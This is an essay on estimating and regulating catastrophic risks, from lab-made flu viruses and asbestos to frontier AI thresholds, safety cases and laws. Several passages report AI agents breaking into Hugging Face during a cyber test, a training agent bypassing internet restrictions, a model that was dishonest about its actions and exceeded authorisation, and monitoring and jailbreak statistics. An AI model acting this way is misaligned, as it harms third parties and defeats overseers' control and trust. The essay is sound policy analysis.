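Virologists have altered bird flu viruses so that they spread through the air between mammals, to learn how a pandemic might start. In 2014 the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity researcher Thomas Inglesby estimated that each year of such work in one laboratory had a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of starting a pandemic. Ron Fouchier, whose laboratory in Rotterdam had made one of the viruses, replied in 2015 that his facility should expect to start a pandemic less than once in 33 billion years. Even the lower end of Lipsitch and Inglesby's range is more than three million times higher than Fouchier's estimate.

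Most of the gap comes from the choice of reference class. Lipsitch and Inglesby took the rate recorded at American high-containment laboratories, about two staff infections per thousand laboratory-years, and multiplied it by a 5% to 60% chance that one infection would spread widely. Fouchier argued that those laboratories were a poor guide to his own, which had extra containment, vaccinated staff, antiviral drugs and quarantine arrangements.

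These precautions should lower the risk, but like a reactor's pumps, they may fail together. A worker who did not notice an exposure might neither take the drugs nor enter quarantine. If there were even a 1 in 1,000 chance that the general record applied to Rotterdam, the risk would be at least 1 in 10 million a year, thousands of times Fouchier's figure. His estimate is much too low to take literally, while the American record may overstate the danger at an unusually careful laboratory. Infection records from laboratories with similar precautions would reduce the difference between the two estimates.

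Later estimates also cover a wide range. The consultancy Gryphon Scientific put the yearly chance of a pandemic from an accident in American research of this kind at 0.002% to 0.1%. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* doubled these figures to include deliberate misuse, then multiplied them by four, assuming that a quarter of the research takes place in the United States. The result is 0.016% to 0.8% a year worldwide, which is still a fifty-fold range.

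Lipsitch and Galvani (2014) argue in *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* that researchers should run such experiments only if the benefits outweigh the risk and no safer method could achieve the same benefits. This argument needs less precision because, if a safer experiment would provide the same knowledge, a funder can prefer it without knowing whether the risk of the more dangerous one is 0.002% or 0.1%.

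Simon Beard, Thomas Rowe and James Fox reviewed methods for quantifying existential hazards in 2020. They compared the methods' rigour, treatment of uncertainty, accessibility to researchers with limited resources, and usefulness for policy, and found no single best method. They were more concerned that researchers often cited figures from poor applications of a method when better ones were available.

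### The 2022 forecasting tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament between June and October 2022. Its 169 participants included specialists in AI and other dangers, and "superforecasters", people with excellent records on shorter-range questions. They made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams, and could earn money by persuading others. Nobody could be paid for correctly predicting human extinction, so the organisers also rewarded participants for predicting one another's forecasts.

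These were the estimates of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100:

| | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Close to 0 | 0.38% | 1% |

After months of argument, the experts' median was still about eight times the superforecasters'. The organisers reported that few people had changed their minds, and a follow-up study traced many of the disagreements to broader differences in worldview. Narayanan and Kapoor take this as a sign that the forecasts mostly reflect the beliefs people brought with them. That seems right about the gap between the groups, because the participants had heard each other's arguments and it is unlikely that one side lacked a fact the other knew.

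Narayanan and Kapoor said that if they had to trust one of the two groups, they would choose the superforecasters, because people trained in forecasting have often predicted better than subject experts. In 2025 the institute checked the tournament's early forecasts and found that the superforecasters had done worse than the experts on AI. The superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts had given 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, and neither was clearly more accurate across all the early questions.

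This makes the superforecasters' general record a weaker reason to prefer 0.38%, but it doesn't show that 3% is right. Rapid progress in mathematics is only one step on any path to extinction, and someone can foresee it while being wrong about the rest. Narayanan and Kapoor favour forecasts of such milestones because people can check them, but the wording has to be precise. They agreed with a 96% forecast on Metaculus of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040, but only because the question defined parity by performance in graduate exams.

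### What a rough number is good for

Estimates can be badly wrong and still rank two dangers correctly. Kent gives the chance of a ten-kilometre asteroid hitting the Earth as about one in 100 million a year, or less than one in a million by 2100. The superforecasters' median estimate for extinction caused by AI is nearly 5,000 times higher. Even if it were a thousand times too high, AI would still rank above the asteroid. But with errors that large, estimates that differ by a factor of three could not show which danger is greater.

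The same reasoning shows when a disagreement matters. Suppose the government in the example with three futures uses one of the tournament's medians as its chance of ruin, keeps the manageable future at 9%, and expects licensing to reduce the ruinous loss to 60% of its unrestricted size. Licensing then has a lower expected loss than unrestricted use if the ruinous loss exceeds about 550 when the chance is 3%, or about 4,500 when it is 0.38%. On either estimate, the government should choose unrestricted use if it puts the loss at 200, and reject unrestricted use if it puts the loss at 10,000. The dispute between the experts and superforecasters affects the choice only if the loss lies between the two thresholds.

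An upper bound on a risk can support a decision to go ahead if it is based on a long record of similar events and the people relying on it have said beforehand how low it must be. Kent wanted experts with no stake in an experiment to help debate that threshold well in advance. Frontier AI has no equivalent of the cosmic rays that have struck the Moon for billions of years, so nobody can yet bound its risk in the same way.

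None of this evidence shows that anyone can tell a 3% chance of an unprecedented disaster from a 0.3% chance. Forecasters could test part of that ability by estimating the probabilities of several hundred rare events whose outcomes will soon be known. They could also forecast earlier steps towards a disaster, such as an AI system evading its developer's controls, and say how each result would change their estimate of the disaster's probability. If the forecasters who did best on those questions also converged in their estimates of extinction risk, officials would have a reason to use those estimates for more than ranking risks.

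## Does waiting bring the knowledge in time?

When nobody can yet tell a 3% chance of disaster from a 0.3% chance, it makes sense for a government to wait if the knowledge will arrive while the government can still use it. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, doubted that it usually would. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), he argued that a technology is easy to change while it is new, but people do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time they find out, companies have invested in it and other industries rely on it, so changing it has become slow and expensive. Scholars now call this the Collingridge dilemma.

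One of his examples was the motor car. Early in the twentieth century, a British royal commission thought the car's most serious problem was the dust it threw up from untarred roads. By the time people worried about exhaust fumes and congestion, they had built their towns around the car. AI may leave less time than the car did. Bengio and colleagues report that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week, and that AI has spread faster than the personal computer.

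Collingridge did not expect better forecasts to solve the problem. He advised favouring decisions whose mistakes show up quickly and cost little to correct.

### The value of keeping an option open

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and independently Claude Henry, showed why it can be better to delay an irreversible decision. Suppose a government is considering flooding a valley for a dam. The dam would bring a loss of 8 if the valley contains a species found nowhere else, and a gain of 10 if it doesn't. The two cases are equally likely, so building now has an expected gain of 1. Now suppose biologists can survey the valley within a year, and the delay would reduce the possible gain from 10 to 8. Waiting has an expected gain of 4, because the government would build only if the survey found no such species. Economists call the benefit of being able to use later information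 "option value".

Only leaving the valley unflooded keeps the option open. People therefore often use the argument to support caution about new technologies. A government that keeps an engineered organism in the laboratory can release it later, but it may be unable to recall one that has spread.

Precautions can be hard to reverse too. If a government closes a field of research, the scientists may move abroad or take up other work. A company that has spent millions on protective equipment cannot recover the money if the danger turns out not to exist. Option value is a reason to choose whichever option is easier to undo. If neither is easy to undo, decision-makers have to compare the losses each could cause.

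### How likely the knowledge must be

Suppose a precaution costs 10 now and would prevent a loss of 1,000, but there is only a 5% chance that the danger is real. Doing nothing has an expected loss of 50, so the precaution is worth taking if the only alternative is never to act. But the government can also wait, at no cost, while researchers study the danger. If the danger is real, the study reveals it in time with probability q, and the government then takes the same precaution at the same price. Otherwise society suffers the full loss. The expected loss from waiting is:

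0.05 × [10q + 1,000(1 − q)] = 50 − 49.5q

This is below 10 only if q is above about 81%. A study with an even chance of succeeding in time leaves an expected loss of about 25, two and a half times the cost of acting now. The threshold depends heavily on the other numbers:

| Change to the example | Waiting is better if q exceeds |
|---|---:|
| No change | 81% |
| The precaution costs 30 | 41% |
| The danger has a 2% chance of being real | 51% |
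| The danger has a 1% chance of being real | 0% |
| The loss would be 10,000 | 98% |

Someone who wants to wait can therefore argue that the precaution is expensive or the danger is improbable, without claiming that research is fast. When the possible loss is larger, the case for waiting requires much more confidence in the research.

A finding also helps only if officials act on it. If researchers have a 90% chance of finding a real danger in time, and officials act on 80% of such findings, q is only 72%, and acting now is better.

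Waiting is harder to justify when the precaution can be temporary. Suppose its cost of 10 is spread evenly over five years, and research shows after one year whether the danger is real. A government that acts now and stops if there is no danger expects to pay 2.4, so waiting is better only if q exceeds 96%. This assumes that stopping costs nothing and that the precaution does not block the research, though Casper and colleagues warn that demanding too much evidence before acting can also block research.

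### Early warnings and late action

In 1898 Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported that asbestos dust had injured people's health and that its particles looked jagged, like glass, under a microscope. The British government decided to ban white asbestos in 1998, and the European Union followed a year later. *Late lessons from early warnings* (European Environment Agency, 2001) collects this history and those of 13 other hazards, including radiation, from which injuries were first reported in 1896.

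Researchers can estimate some of the harm caused by delay. *The Precautionary Principle*, a page by the campaign group International Ban Asbestos Secretariat, quotes a Dutch calculation from the agency's asbestos chapter. The Netherlands banned asbestos in 1993 and expected 52,600 victims between 1969 and 2030. A ban in 1965 would have spared about 34,000 of them, or nearly two-thirds.

Asbestos cancers appear decades after people inhale the dust, so by the time the first deaths became obvious, many more were unavoidable. The chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) that damaged the ozone layer caused a similar problem. Scientists gave a clear warning in 1974 and governments agreed to limit CFCs in 1987, but the European Environment Agency still expected thousands of extra skin cancers over the following fifty years. The preface to the agency's report suggests that the delays in its cases were due more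 to a lack of political will than to a lack of trusted information.

These histories show that waiting can fail even when the warning comes early, but they don't show how often it fails. The second volume of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) acknowledges that most cases in both volumes are missed dangers. But PreventionWeb, a site about disaster risk, counts five stories in the second volume in which a quick response to a warning was beneficial.

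### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

While preparing the first volume, the agency's editors asked industry representatives for examples of precautions that had proved unnecessary, but received none they considered suitable. For the second, Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, searched the literature and interviewed experts, and found 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm. They counted a case as genuine only if a regulator had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" that the risk did not exist. Adding up the entries in their list gives these totals:

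| Verdict | Cases |
|---|---:|
| The risk was real | 28 |
| The evidence was still unsettled | 32 |
| Nobody regulated the activity | 11 |
| Critics had defined the risk too narrowly | 7 |
| Reducing one risk would have increased another | 6 |
| Genuine false alarm | 4 |

The four genuine false alarms all occurred in the United States: a mass vaccination against swine flu in 1976, warning labels on the sweetener saccharin from 1977, regulators' reluctance to approve food irradiation, and a 1971 decision to plant extra corn in case a crop disease returned.

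The swine flu decision was partly about option value. In January 1976 a new strain infected twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey, and one died. The strain resembled the virus behind the 1918 pandemic. One member of the government's vaccine committee suggested making the vaccine but storing it until there was a clearer sign of an epidemic. Some of his colleagues thought people would fall ill before the vaccine could reach them, which in the worked example means they thought q was too low. In the 1957 pandemic, health workers had given only about a quarter of the doses before the disease became widespread.

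Health workers vaccinated about 40 million people, but the epidemic never came. By mid-December, officials had reports of 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, including six deaths. They stopped the programme because of a possible link to the vaccine. Hansen and Tickner do not consider the original decision to vaccinate obviously wrong, given what scientists knew at the time.

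The review concludes that false alarms are "few and far between", but its evidence does not establish this. Most of its cases came from four works, mostly by critics of regulation. The review therefore shows that many of those critics' examples do not hold up as false alarms, but it does not test a representative sample of warnings. Also, if all 32 undecided cases had involved regulation and later proved harmless, there would be 36 false alarms and only 28 real risks.

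*Regulatory False Positives* (Cox, 2007) objects to how an earlier article, *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007), judged its cases. Cox argues that the article called many highly uncertain risks real, for instance by treating regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as true values. Such criteria could hide false alarms. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might classify some cases differently.

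The definition also excludes harm from alarms that never led to regulation. After a small 1998 study suggested that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine might cause autism, British vaccination rates fell, even though health agencies still recommended the vaccine.

A different list of cases gives a much higher proportion of mistaken warnings. The sociologist Allan Mazur examined 31 public warnings from 1948 to 1971 that an earlier researcher had collected. He judged 18 valid and 13 mistaken, according to *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of his book published by Resources. Warnings from ordinary research at recognised scientific institutions were true more often than those from officials or campaigners, and the amount of publicity a warning received made no difference to how likely it was to be true. Many of the 13 may not have led to regulation, so 13 out of 31 is not directly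 comparable with 4 out of 88. Neither proportion is a good guide to how often warnings of global catastrophe are mistaken, since almost all the cases concern more limited harms.

### A pause that produced evidence

The list of 88 omits a likely candidate for a false alarm, which concerned recombinant DNA, made by joining genetic material from different organisms. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten other scientists asked colleagues worldwide to postpone certain experiments with it. They worried that altered bacteria might escape and spread antibiotic resistance or genes from tumour viruses.

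In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed that most of the research could resume under containment that matched the estimated danger, and that the riskiest experiments should wait. The US National Institutes of Health, which funded much of the work, issued guidelines in 1976.

Researchers then tested some of the fears and found that their weakened strain of *E. coli* bacteria survived poorly outside the laboratory. In another experiment, bacteria carrying the DNA of a mouse tumour virus were far less infectious to mice than the virus itself. The institutes began to relax the guidelines in the late 1970s, and by the early 1980s most experiments faced few special restrictions.

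This resembled the temporary precaution in the worked example. The full pause covered only some experiments and lasted months, and the containment rules let scientists collect the missing evidence. It also helped that few laboratories could do the work and many depended on the same funder. The outcome does not show whether the precautions prevented an accident or were never needed.

### Mirror life

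Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, but life mainly uses one form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists, some of whom had worked towards creating mirror cells, published *Confronting risks of mirror life* in *Science*. They warned that such a bacterium might evade immune defences and natural predators, spread widely, and cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants. They thought the technology was at least a decade away and recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria unless compelling evidence showed that they would be safe.

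Scientists continued the discussion at conferences in Paris in June 2025 and Manchester that September. They disagreed about how early in the process research should stop, because individual mirror molecules may be useful as medicines and can't reproduce. In January 2026 the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* observed that the international community still had no plan to deal with the risk.

Option value is a strong reason not to build a mirror bacterium yet. Nobody depends on one, and researchers can develop mirror medicines without it. They can also test parts of the warning safely, for example by studying how immune cells respond to mirror molecules. The warning came before an industry had formed, so Collingridge's dilemma is unusually mild. But a voluntary agreement may not last if many more laboratories become able to afford the necessary tools.

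### The biology trial

Some AI developers added safeguards in 2025 in case their models helped novices make biological weapons. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of whether such models help novices do real laboratory work.

Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience attended up to 39 four-hour sessions. They worked alone on tasks that modelled parts of making a virus from its genetic sequence. All could search the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the leading AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. The staff who judged the results did not know who had access to the models.

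Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference well within chance. But people with AI got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers monitored. In an analysis added after the trial, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.7 to 2.6.

The trial had little power to detect a difference because so few people succeeded. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rate they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The result is useful evidence against a very large benefit to novices from those models, but it does not rule out a smaller one, and Hong and colleagues caution against using it as a worst-case estimate. The trial also left out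 some obstacles that a real attacker would face, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory.

The models were from mid-2025, but the results appeared in February 2026, almost six months after the laboratory work ended. A government that had waited for the results would have learned about models that developers had already replaced.

### When the test runs out

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures progress by the length of the tasks a model can complete. A model's "time horizon" is the time a skilled person would need for a task that the model completes on half its attempts. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR estimated a time horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. A correction in March 2026 lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%.

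METR's January figures implied that the time horizon had doubled about every 89 days since 2024. At that rate, it would have roughly quadrupled between the end of the biology trial and the publication of its results. METR's tasks are mainly in software, so this does not show that AI's usefulness in a laboratory quadrupled too.

In May 2026 METR reported a time horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, but warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. Two models above that level could differ greatly in ability, and METR could not tell by how much. Longer tasks would help, but METR would have to time skilled people on them, which is slow and expensive when the work lasts weeks.

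### Evidence from an incident

Some evidence about AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, came from real harm. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI found that its agents, which were taking part in a test of their cybersecurity abilities, were probably responsible. METR, an outside investigator, later found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack.

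On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. In September, Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into the company over the break-in.

The evidence was informative and changed what a leading developer did. But an evaluation meant to measure a danger had caused harm, and the victim disclosed the attack before the developer identified its own agents as the attackers. Evidence that arrived this way would come too late to prevent an irreversible disaster.

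### What would show that evidence is keeping pace

A trial of new models would need to produce results before developers replaced those models. Hong and colleagues already have a tested design, so repeating their trial could take less preparation, and the researchers could agree beforehand to release preliminary results within weeks. They would also need enough participants, or tasks easy enough for more people to complete, to detect effects that matter but are not enormous.

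Developers could publish whether they first learned of each serious failure from a test, an incident or an outsider, along with the dates when the failure began, when somebody noticed it and when the company fixed it. If the numbers in the worked example applied, the company would need to find and correct more than about four in five real dangers before they caused harm.

Such a record would still omit unnoticed failures. To estimate how many they miss, evaluators could have a separate team train faults into some models, then search for those faults without being told what they are. Suppose they found nine in ten, but usually took eight months while the developer released a new model every four. Waiting for their results before restricting a model would then be a poor plan.

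## Who has to prove safety or danger?

If evidence will not arrive in time, the outcome often depends on who has the burden of proof. In the example with three futures, licensing does better than unrestricted use once the chance of ruin is above about 14%. Suppose experts can only say that this chance is between 1% and 20%. Neither the developer nor the government can prove its case with this evidence, so the developer will need a licence if it has to show that the chance is below 14%, but anyone may use the technology if the government has to show that the chance is above 14%.

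### Drugs, reactors and ordinary products

In the United States, a company that wants to sell a new drug must first show the Food and Drug Administration that the drug is safe and effective. A company that wants to run a nuclear reactor must show the Nuclear Regulatory Commission that the plant meets the commission's safety requirements. Companies that make toasters need no such approval. The Consumer Product Safety Commission can ban a toaster, but only after finding that it creates an unreasonable risk of injury.

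In 1960 the American drug reviewer Frances Kelsey received an application to sell thalidomide, a sedative already on the market in Europe. She had no proof that it was dangerous, but she kept telling the company that its safety data were inadequate. While she waited for better data, doctors abroad linked the drug to severe birth defects in thousands of children. Thalidomide never went on general sale in the United States as a sedative.

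US asbestos regulation followed the opposite rule, under which the regulator had to justify a ban. The Environmental Protection Agency banned most asbestos products in 1989, after ten years of study. In 1991 a federal court struck down most of the ban without finding that asbestos was safe, largely because the agency had not shown that milder measures would fail.

These cases show that an outcome can depend on who bears the burden of proof, but not who should bear it. Critics of drug licensing can point to patients who died while waiting for medicines that turned out to work.

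### What moving the burden changes

The burden matters when neither side can prove its case. The table shows what happens then.

| Who has to prove what | Technology is in fact safe | Technology is in fact dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer must prove safety** | False alarm | Correct restriction |
| **Authority must prove danger** | Correct permission | Missed danger |

Suppose 90 out of 100 new technologies are safe and 10 are dangerous, and tests give a clear and correct answer for half of each group. That leaves 45 safe technologies and 5 dangerous ones unresolved. If the authority has to prove danger, it permits all 50, including the 5 dangerous ones. If developers have to prove safety, the authority restricts all 50, including the 45 safe ones.

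Putting the burden on developers therefore does less harm only if a missed danger is more than nine times as bad as a false alarm. That is easy to believe of an irreversible catastrophe, but less so of a faulty household appliance. Better tests make the choice between the two rules less important. If tests resolved 90% of cases, putting the burden on developers would cause 9 false alarms, while putting it on those who claim danger would cause 1 missed danger.

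The amount of proof required matters too. A developer could probably never prove that a new technology's chance of causing disaster was below one in a billion, so requiring that proof would amount to a ban.

The burden of proof also affects who looks for evidence. A company that can sell its product until someone proves it dangerous has little reason to test for dangers. A company that has to prove safety first has a reason to pay for tests, but also to design tests that its product will pass.

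### The "cannot rule out" rule

Some frontier AI developers have put part of the burden on themselves. Their rule works roughly like this:

1. The developer describes a dangerous ability, called a capability threshold, and the safeguards that a model with that ability would need.
2. It tests each new model for the ability.
3. If the tests show that the model falls well short of the threshold, the developer keeps its ordinary safeguards.
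4. If the tests show that the model has the ability, or cannot exclude it, the developer applies the stronger safeguards.
5. It continues testing, and may remove the extra safeguards if the model turns out to fall short.

Anthropic applied this rule to its model Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires stronger protection unless the company has determined that a model is far enough below the threshold. The company had determined this for its previous model, but not for Opus 4.

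Anthropic therefore released Opus 4 with a set of measures called AI Safety Level 3. These included classifiers, which are separate AI systems that block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and more than 100 security controls against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. One control limits how fast data can leave the company's systems, which would slow a thief because the weights make up a very large file. Anthropic did rule out the need for the next level up, so it still needed evidence to justify stopping at Level 3.

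In July 2025 OpenAI treated its new AI agent, ChatGPT Agent, as "High" in biological and chemical capability, although it acknowledged having no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Fortune (2025) reported that the extra safeguards included refusing suspicious requests and sending some to experts for review. NTI's *Risky Business* praised the decision as an example for other developers.

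Nobody has yet shown whether these safeguards were necessary, and the biology trial of mid-2025 models did not answer the question. If the two companies had waited for proof of danger, they would have released both systems without the safeguards.

### Astra

The rule faced a more serious test with GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August 2026, before the model's release, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, one step above High. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model is Critical if it can do either of two things:

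- find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help;
- plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a general goal.

OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. When an alert suggests a serious breach, the burden of proof is on showing that the alert is false, and staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can do so within 30 minutes. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers.

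By 1 September OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the threshold. Astra had scored 100% on a test of exploiting known flaws, but some of the answers might have been in its training data. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a second test, built from 20 more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did much better than its predecessor, and found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In a separate expert-led assessment, it broke out of a browser's protections and ran commands on the host computer.

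The suspicion was correct by OpenAI's definition. When the company confirmed it, stricter controls had already been in place for more than three weeks. A developer that waited for confirmation would have left its most dangerous model under weaker controls for those weeks.

### The developer as judge

A developer that accepts its model may be dangerous still has to decide whether the safeguards are good enough. OpenAI itself made that judgement about Astra. It released the model in September and limited access to the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers.

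Some of the evidence on Astra's safeguards was encouraging. In tests with requests designed to get around them, Astra refused 91.5%, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. But if each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried 20 times would get past the refusals at least once about 83% of the time. Preventing misuse therefore depends heavily on other safeguards, such as classifiers and account monitoring.

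OpenAI also gave models planted opportunities to attack the surrounding computer systems, to test whether they would do so instead of their assigned task. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol took the opportunity in 56% of tests, and Astra in none. That is a large improvement, unless Astra was better at recognising the tests.

Stronger safeguards also cause false alarms. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) notes that Astra's safeguards could stop legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity. People who need the most advanced abilities to defend their systems have to wait for access.

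A more basic objection is that the developer can change the rule. OpenAI used to say it would not release a model that posed more than a "medium" risk. In April 2025 it said it might consider releasing one that posed a "critical" risk if a rival had already released something similar, according to Fortune (2025). Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that in August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting its framework again as its models approached the thresholds.

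Some revision is reasonable, since nobody in 2023 could have written perfect rules for the models of 2026. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes updates as a normal part of these policies. But a company usually profits from looser rules, and it may be most tempted to loosen them just as a valuable model reaches a threshold. Bengio and colleagues report that twelve companies published or updated frontier safety policies in 2025, and that most such efforts to manage risk remain voluntary.

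### Competition and the calls to slow down

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its policy commitment to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

The argument for this policy is sensible, since a careful company that stops alone may only hand the lead to a careless one. But if every company followed it, only one with a clear lead would ever pause. In a close race none would pause, even though that is when companies are under the most pressure to cut corners. OpenAI's 2025 exception creates a similar problem, since one reckless release could loosen the limits on every other company.

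In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing evaluators inside the companies, having democratic governments and industry jointly control the pace of AI, and coordinating with China. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, agreed that development should slow down, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Cheng (2026) observed in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* that other forces were still pushing for acceleration.

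OpenAI then cancelled the release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after tests showed that it was sometimes dishonest about its actions and went beyond what users had authorised. Anthropic postponed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks. The Business Times' *'Beyond our control'* reports that Amodei called this delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

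These delays show that companies can hold back despite competition. They are weaker evidence that a company would hold back if doing so threatened its position. Altman described OpenAI's cancellation as fairly normal, since the model would not have been good for users. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thought the cancellation left Anthropic with a strong enough lead to hold back as well. Anthropic's revised policy would allow a delay by the leader anyway.

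Companies also find it hard to tell whether their rivals are equally careful. OpenAI complained that it had put itself at a competitive disadvantage by pausing training without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a joint standards body by early 2027, which could help if it checks what its members do.

### Safety cases

A threshold rule covers only the dangers on the developer's list. With a safety case, the developer has to make a positive case for safety even if no test has found a danger. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) defines a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to deploy in a given way. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, add that the argument should be defensible, and note that safety-critical industries have long used such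 arguments.

A simple safety case for training a model might look like this:

| Claim | Possible evidence |
|---|---|
| The model cannot reach the internet | Strong models tried to break out and failed |
| Monitors would notice an attempt | They caught nearly all the attempts that staff had planted |
| Staff would stop the training in time | Records of how quickly they responded in drills |

A reviewer can challenge each line separately. For example, if the models that tried to break out were weaker than the model in training, their failure would prove little.

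On 28 September 2026, OpenAI proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* presents full safety cases as an ideal the company is working towards. Some of the problems in 2026 began before release, so a rule that applied only at release would have come too late. In September, for example, an agent in training bypassed OpenAI's internet restrictions and contacted a public chatbot.

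The proposed procedure includes several checks, which 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn:

1. The training team writes the safety case.
2. Another employee writes a dissenting report that looks for flaws, and the team has to respond.
3. Senior leaders, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, review the case. Any of them can stop the run.
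4. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, training pauses automatically.
5. If someone finds a new problem that could invalidate the case, the company starts its plan for pausing the affected runs.

Giving each reviewer a veto favours caution. Suppose three reviewers each have a 50% chance of spotting a fatal flaw and a 10% chance of wrongly objecting to a sound plan. If they judge independently, at least one will block a flawed plan 87.5% of the time, but they will also block about 27% of sound plans. Reviewers who work for the same company, read the same document and want the same model to succeed are unlikely to be fully independent, so they may catch fewer flaws.

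The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that the guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not the model's later use. By 18 November, though, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, or from internal use to release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) also says the company now considers it responsible to train frontier models with no live internet access.

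OpenAI concedes that it is hard to make safety cases for AI as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, because each new level of ability can bring unexpected behaviour. The correction Ord and colleagues proposed for flaws in safety reports also applies to safety cases.

### What the law requires

Three laws now cover or will soon cover frontier developers:

| Law | Main duties | Start |
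|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Test the most capable models, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, protect models from theft | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
| California's Senate Bill 53 | Publish and follow a safety framework, report critical incidents, protect whistleblowers | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Publish a safety plan and report serious incidents within 72 hours | January 2027 |

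None of these rules requires a developer to prove to a regulator that a model is safe before releasing it, as a drug company must. They do place smaller burdens on developers. The EU presumes that a model belongs in its strictest category for general-purpose AI if training it took more than 10^25 calculations. A developer who disagrees has to argue that the model poses no serious risk at the European level. The EU's voluntary code of practice also asks developers to go ahead only if they judge the risks acceptable, though they set their own criteria.

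California's law requires large developers to explain each year how they identify and reduce catastrophic risks (Aesop Academy, 2026). Developers write this framework themselves, but the state can fine them for breaking it. To win such a case, the state must show that the company broke its own rules, which is much easier than showing that a model could cause a catastrophe. A company can weaken its framework, but it must publish and justify the change.

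OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to meet its legal duties in California and the EU. Its Preparedness Framework, which contains the "cannot rule out" decisions, includes voluntary commitments beyond what the law requires.

There is no equivalent federal law. In September, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) set out OpenAI's support for mandatory national safety rules, and for state laws until Congress acts. On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) gave a more detailed plan based on five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, limits on how quickly AI can improve itself, and control over the general pace of development. Under this plan, the government could block a model if its safeguards were no longer adequate for its abilities.

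He also wants developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to improve its successors. Anthropic, acting alone, plans to try waiting only 14 days, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). The gap suggests that a company will accept a stricter rule if its rivals have to follow it too.

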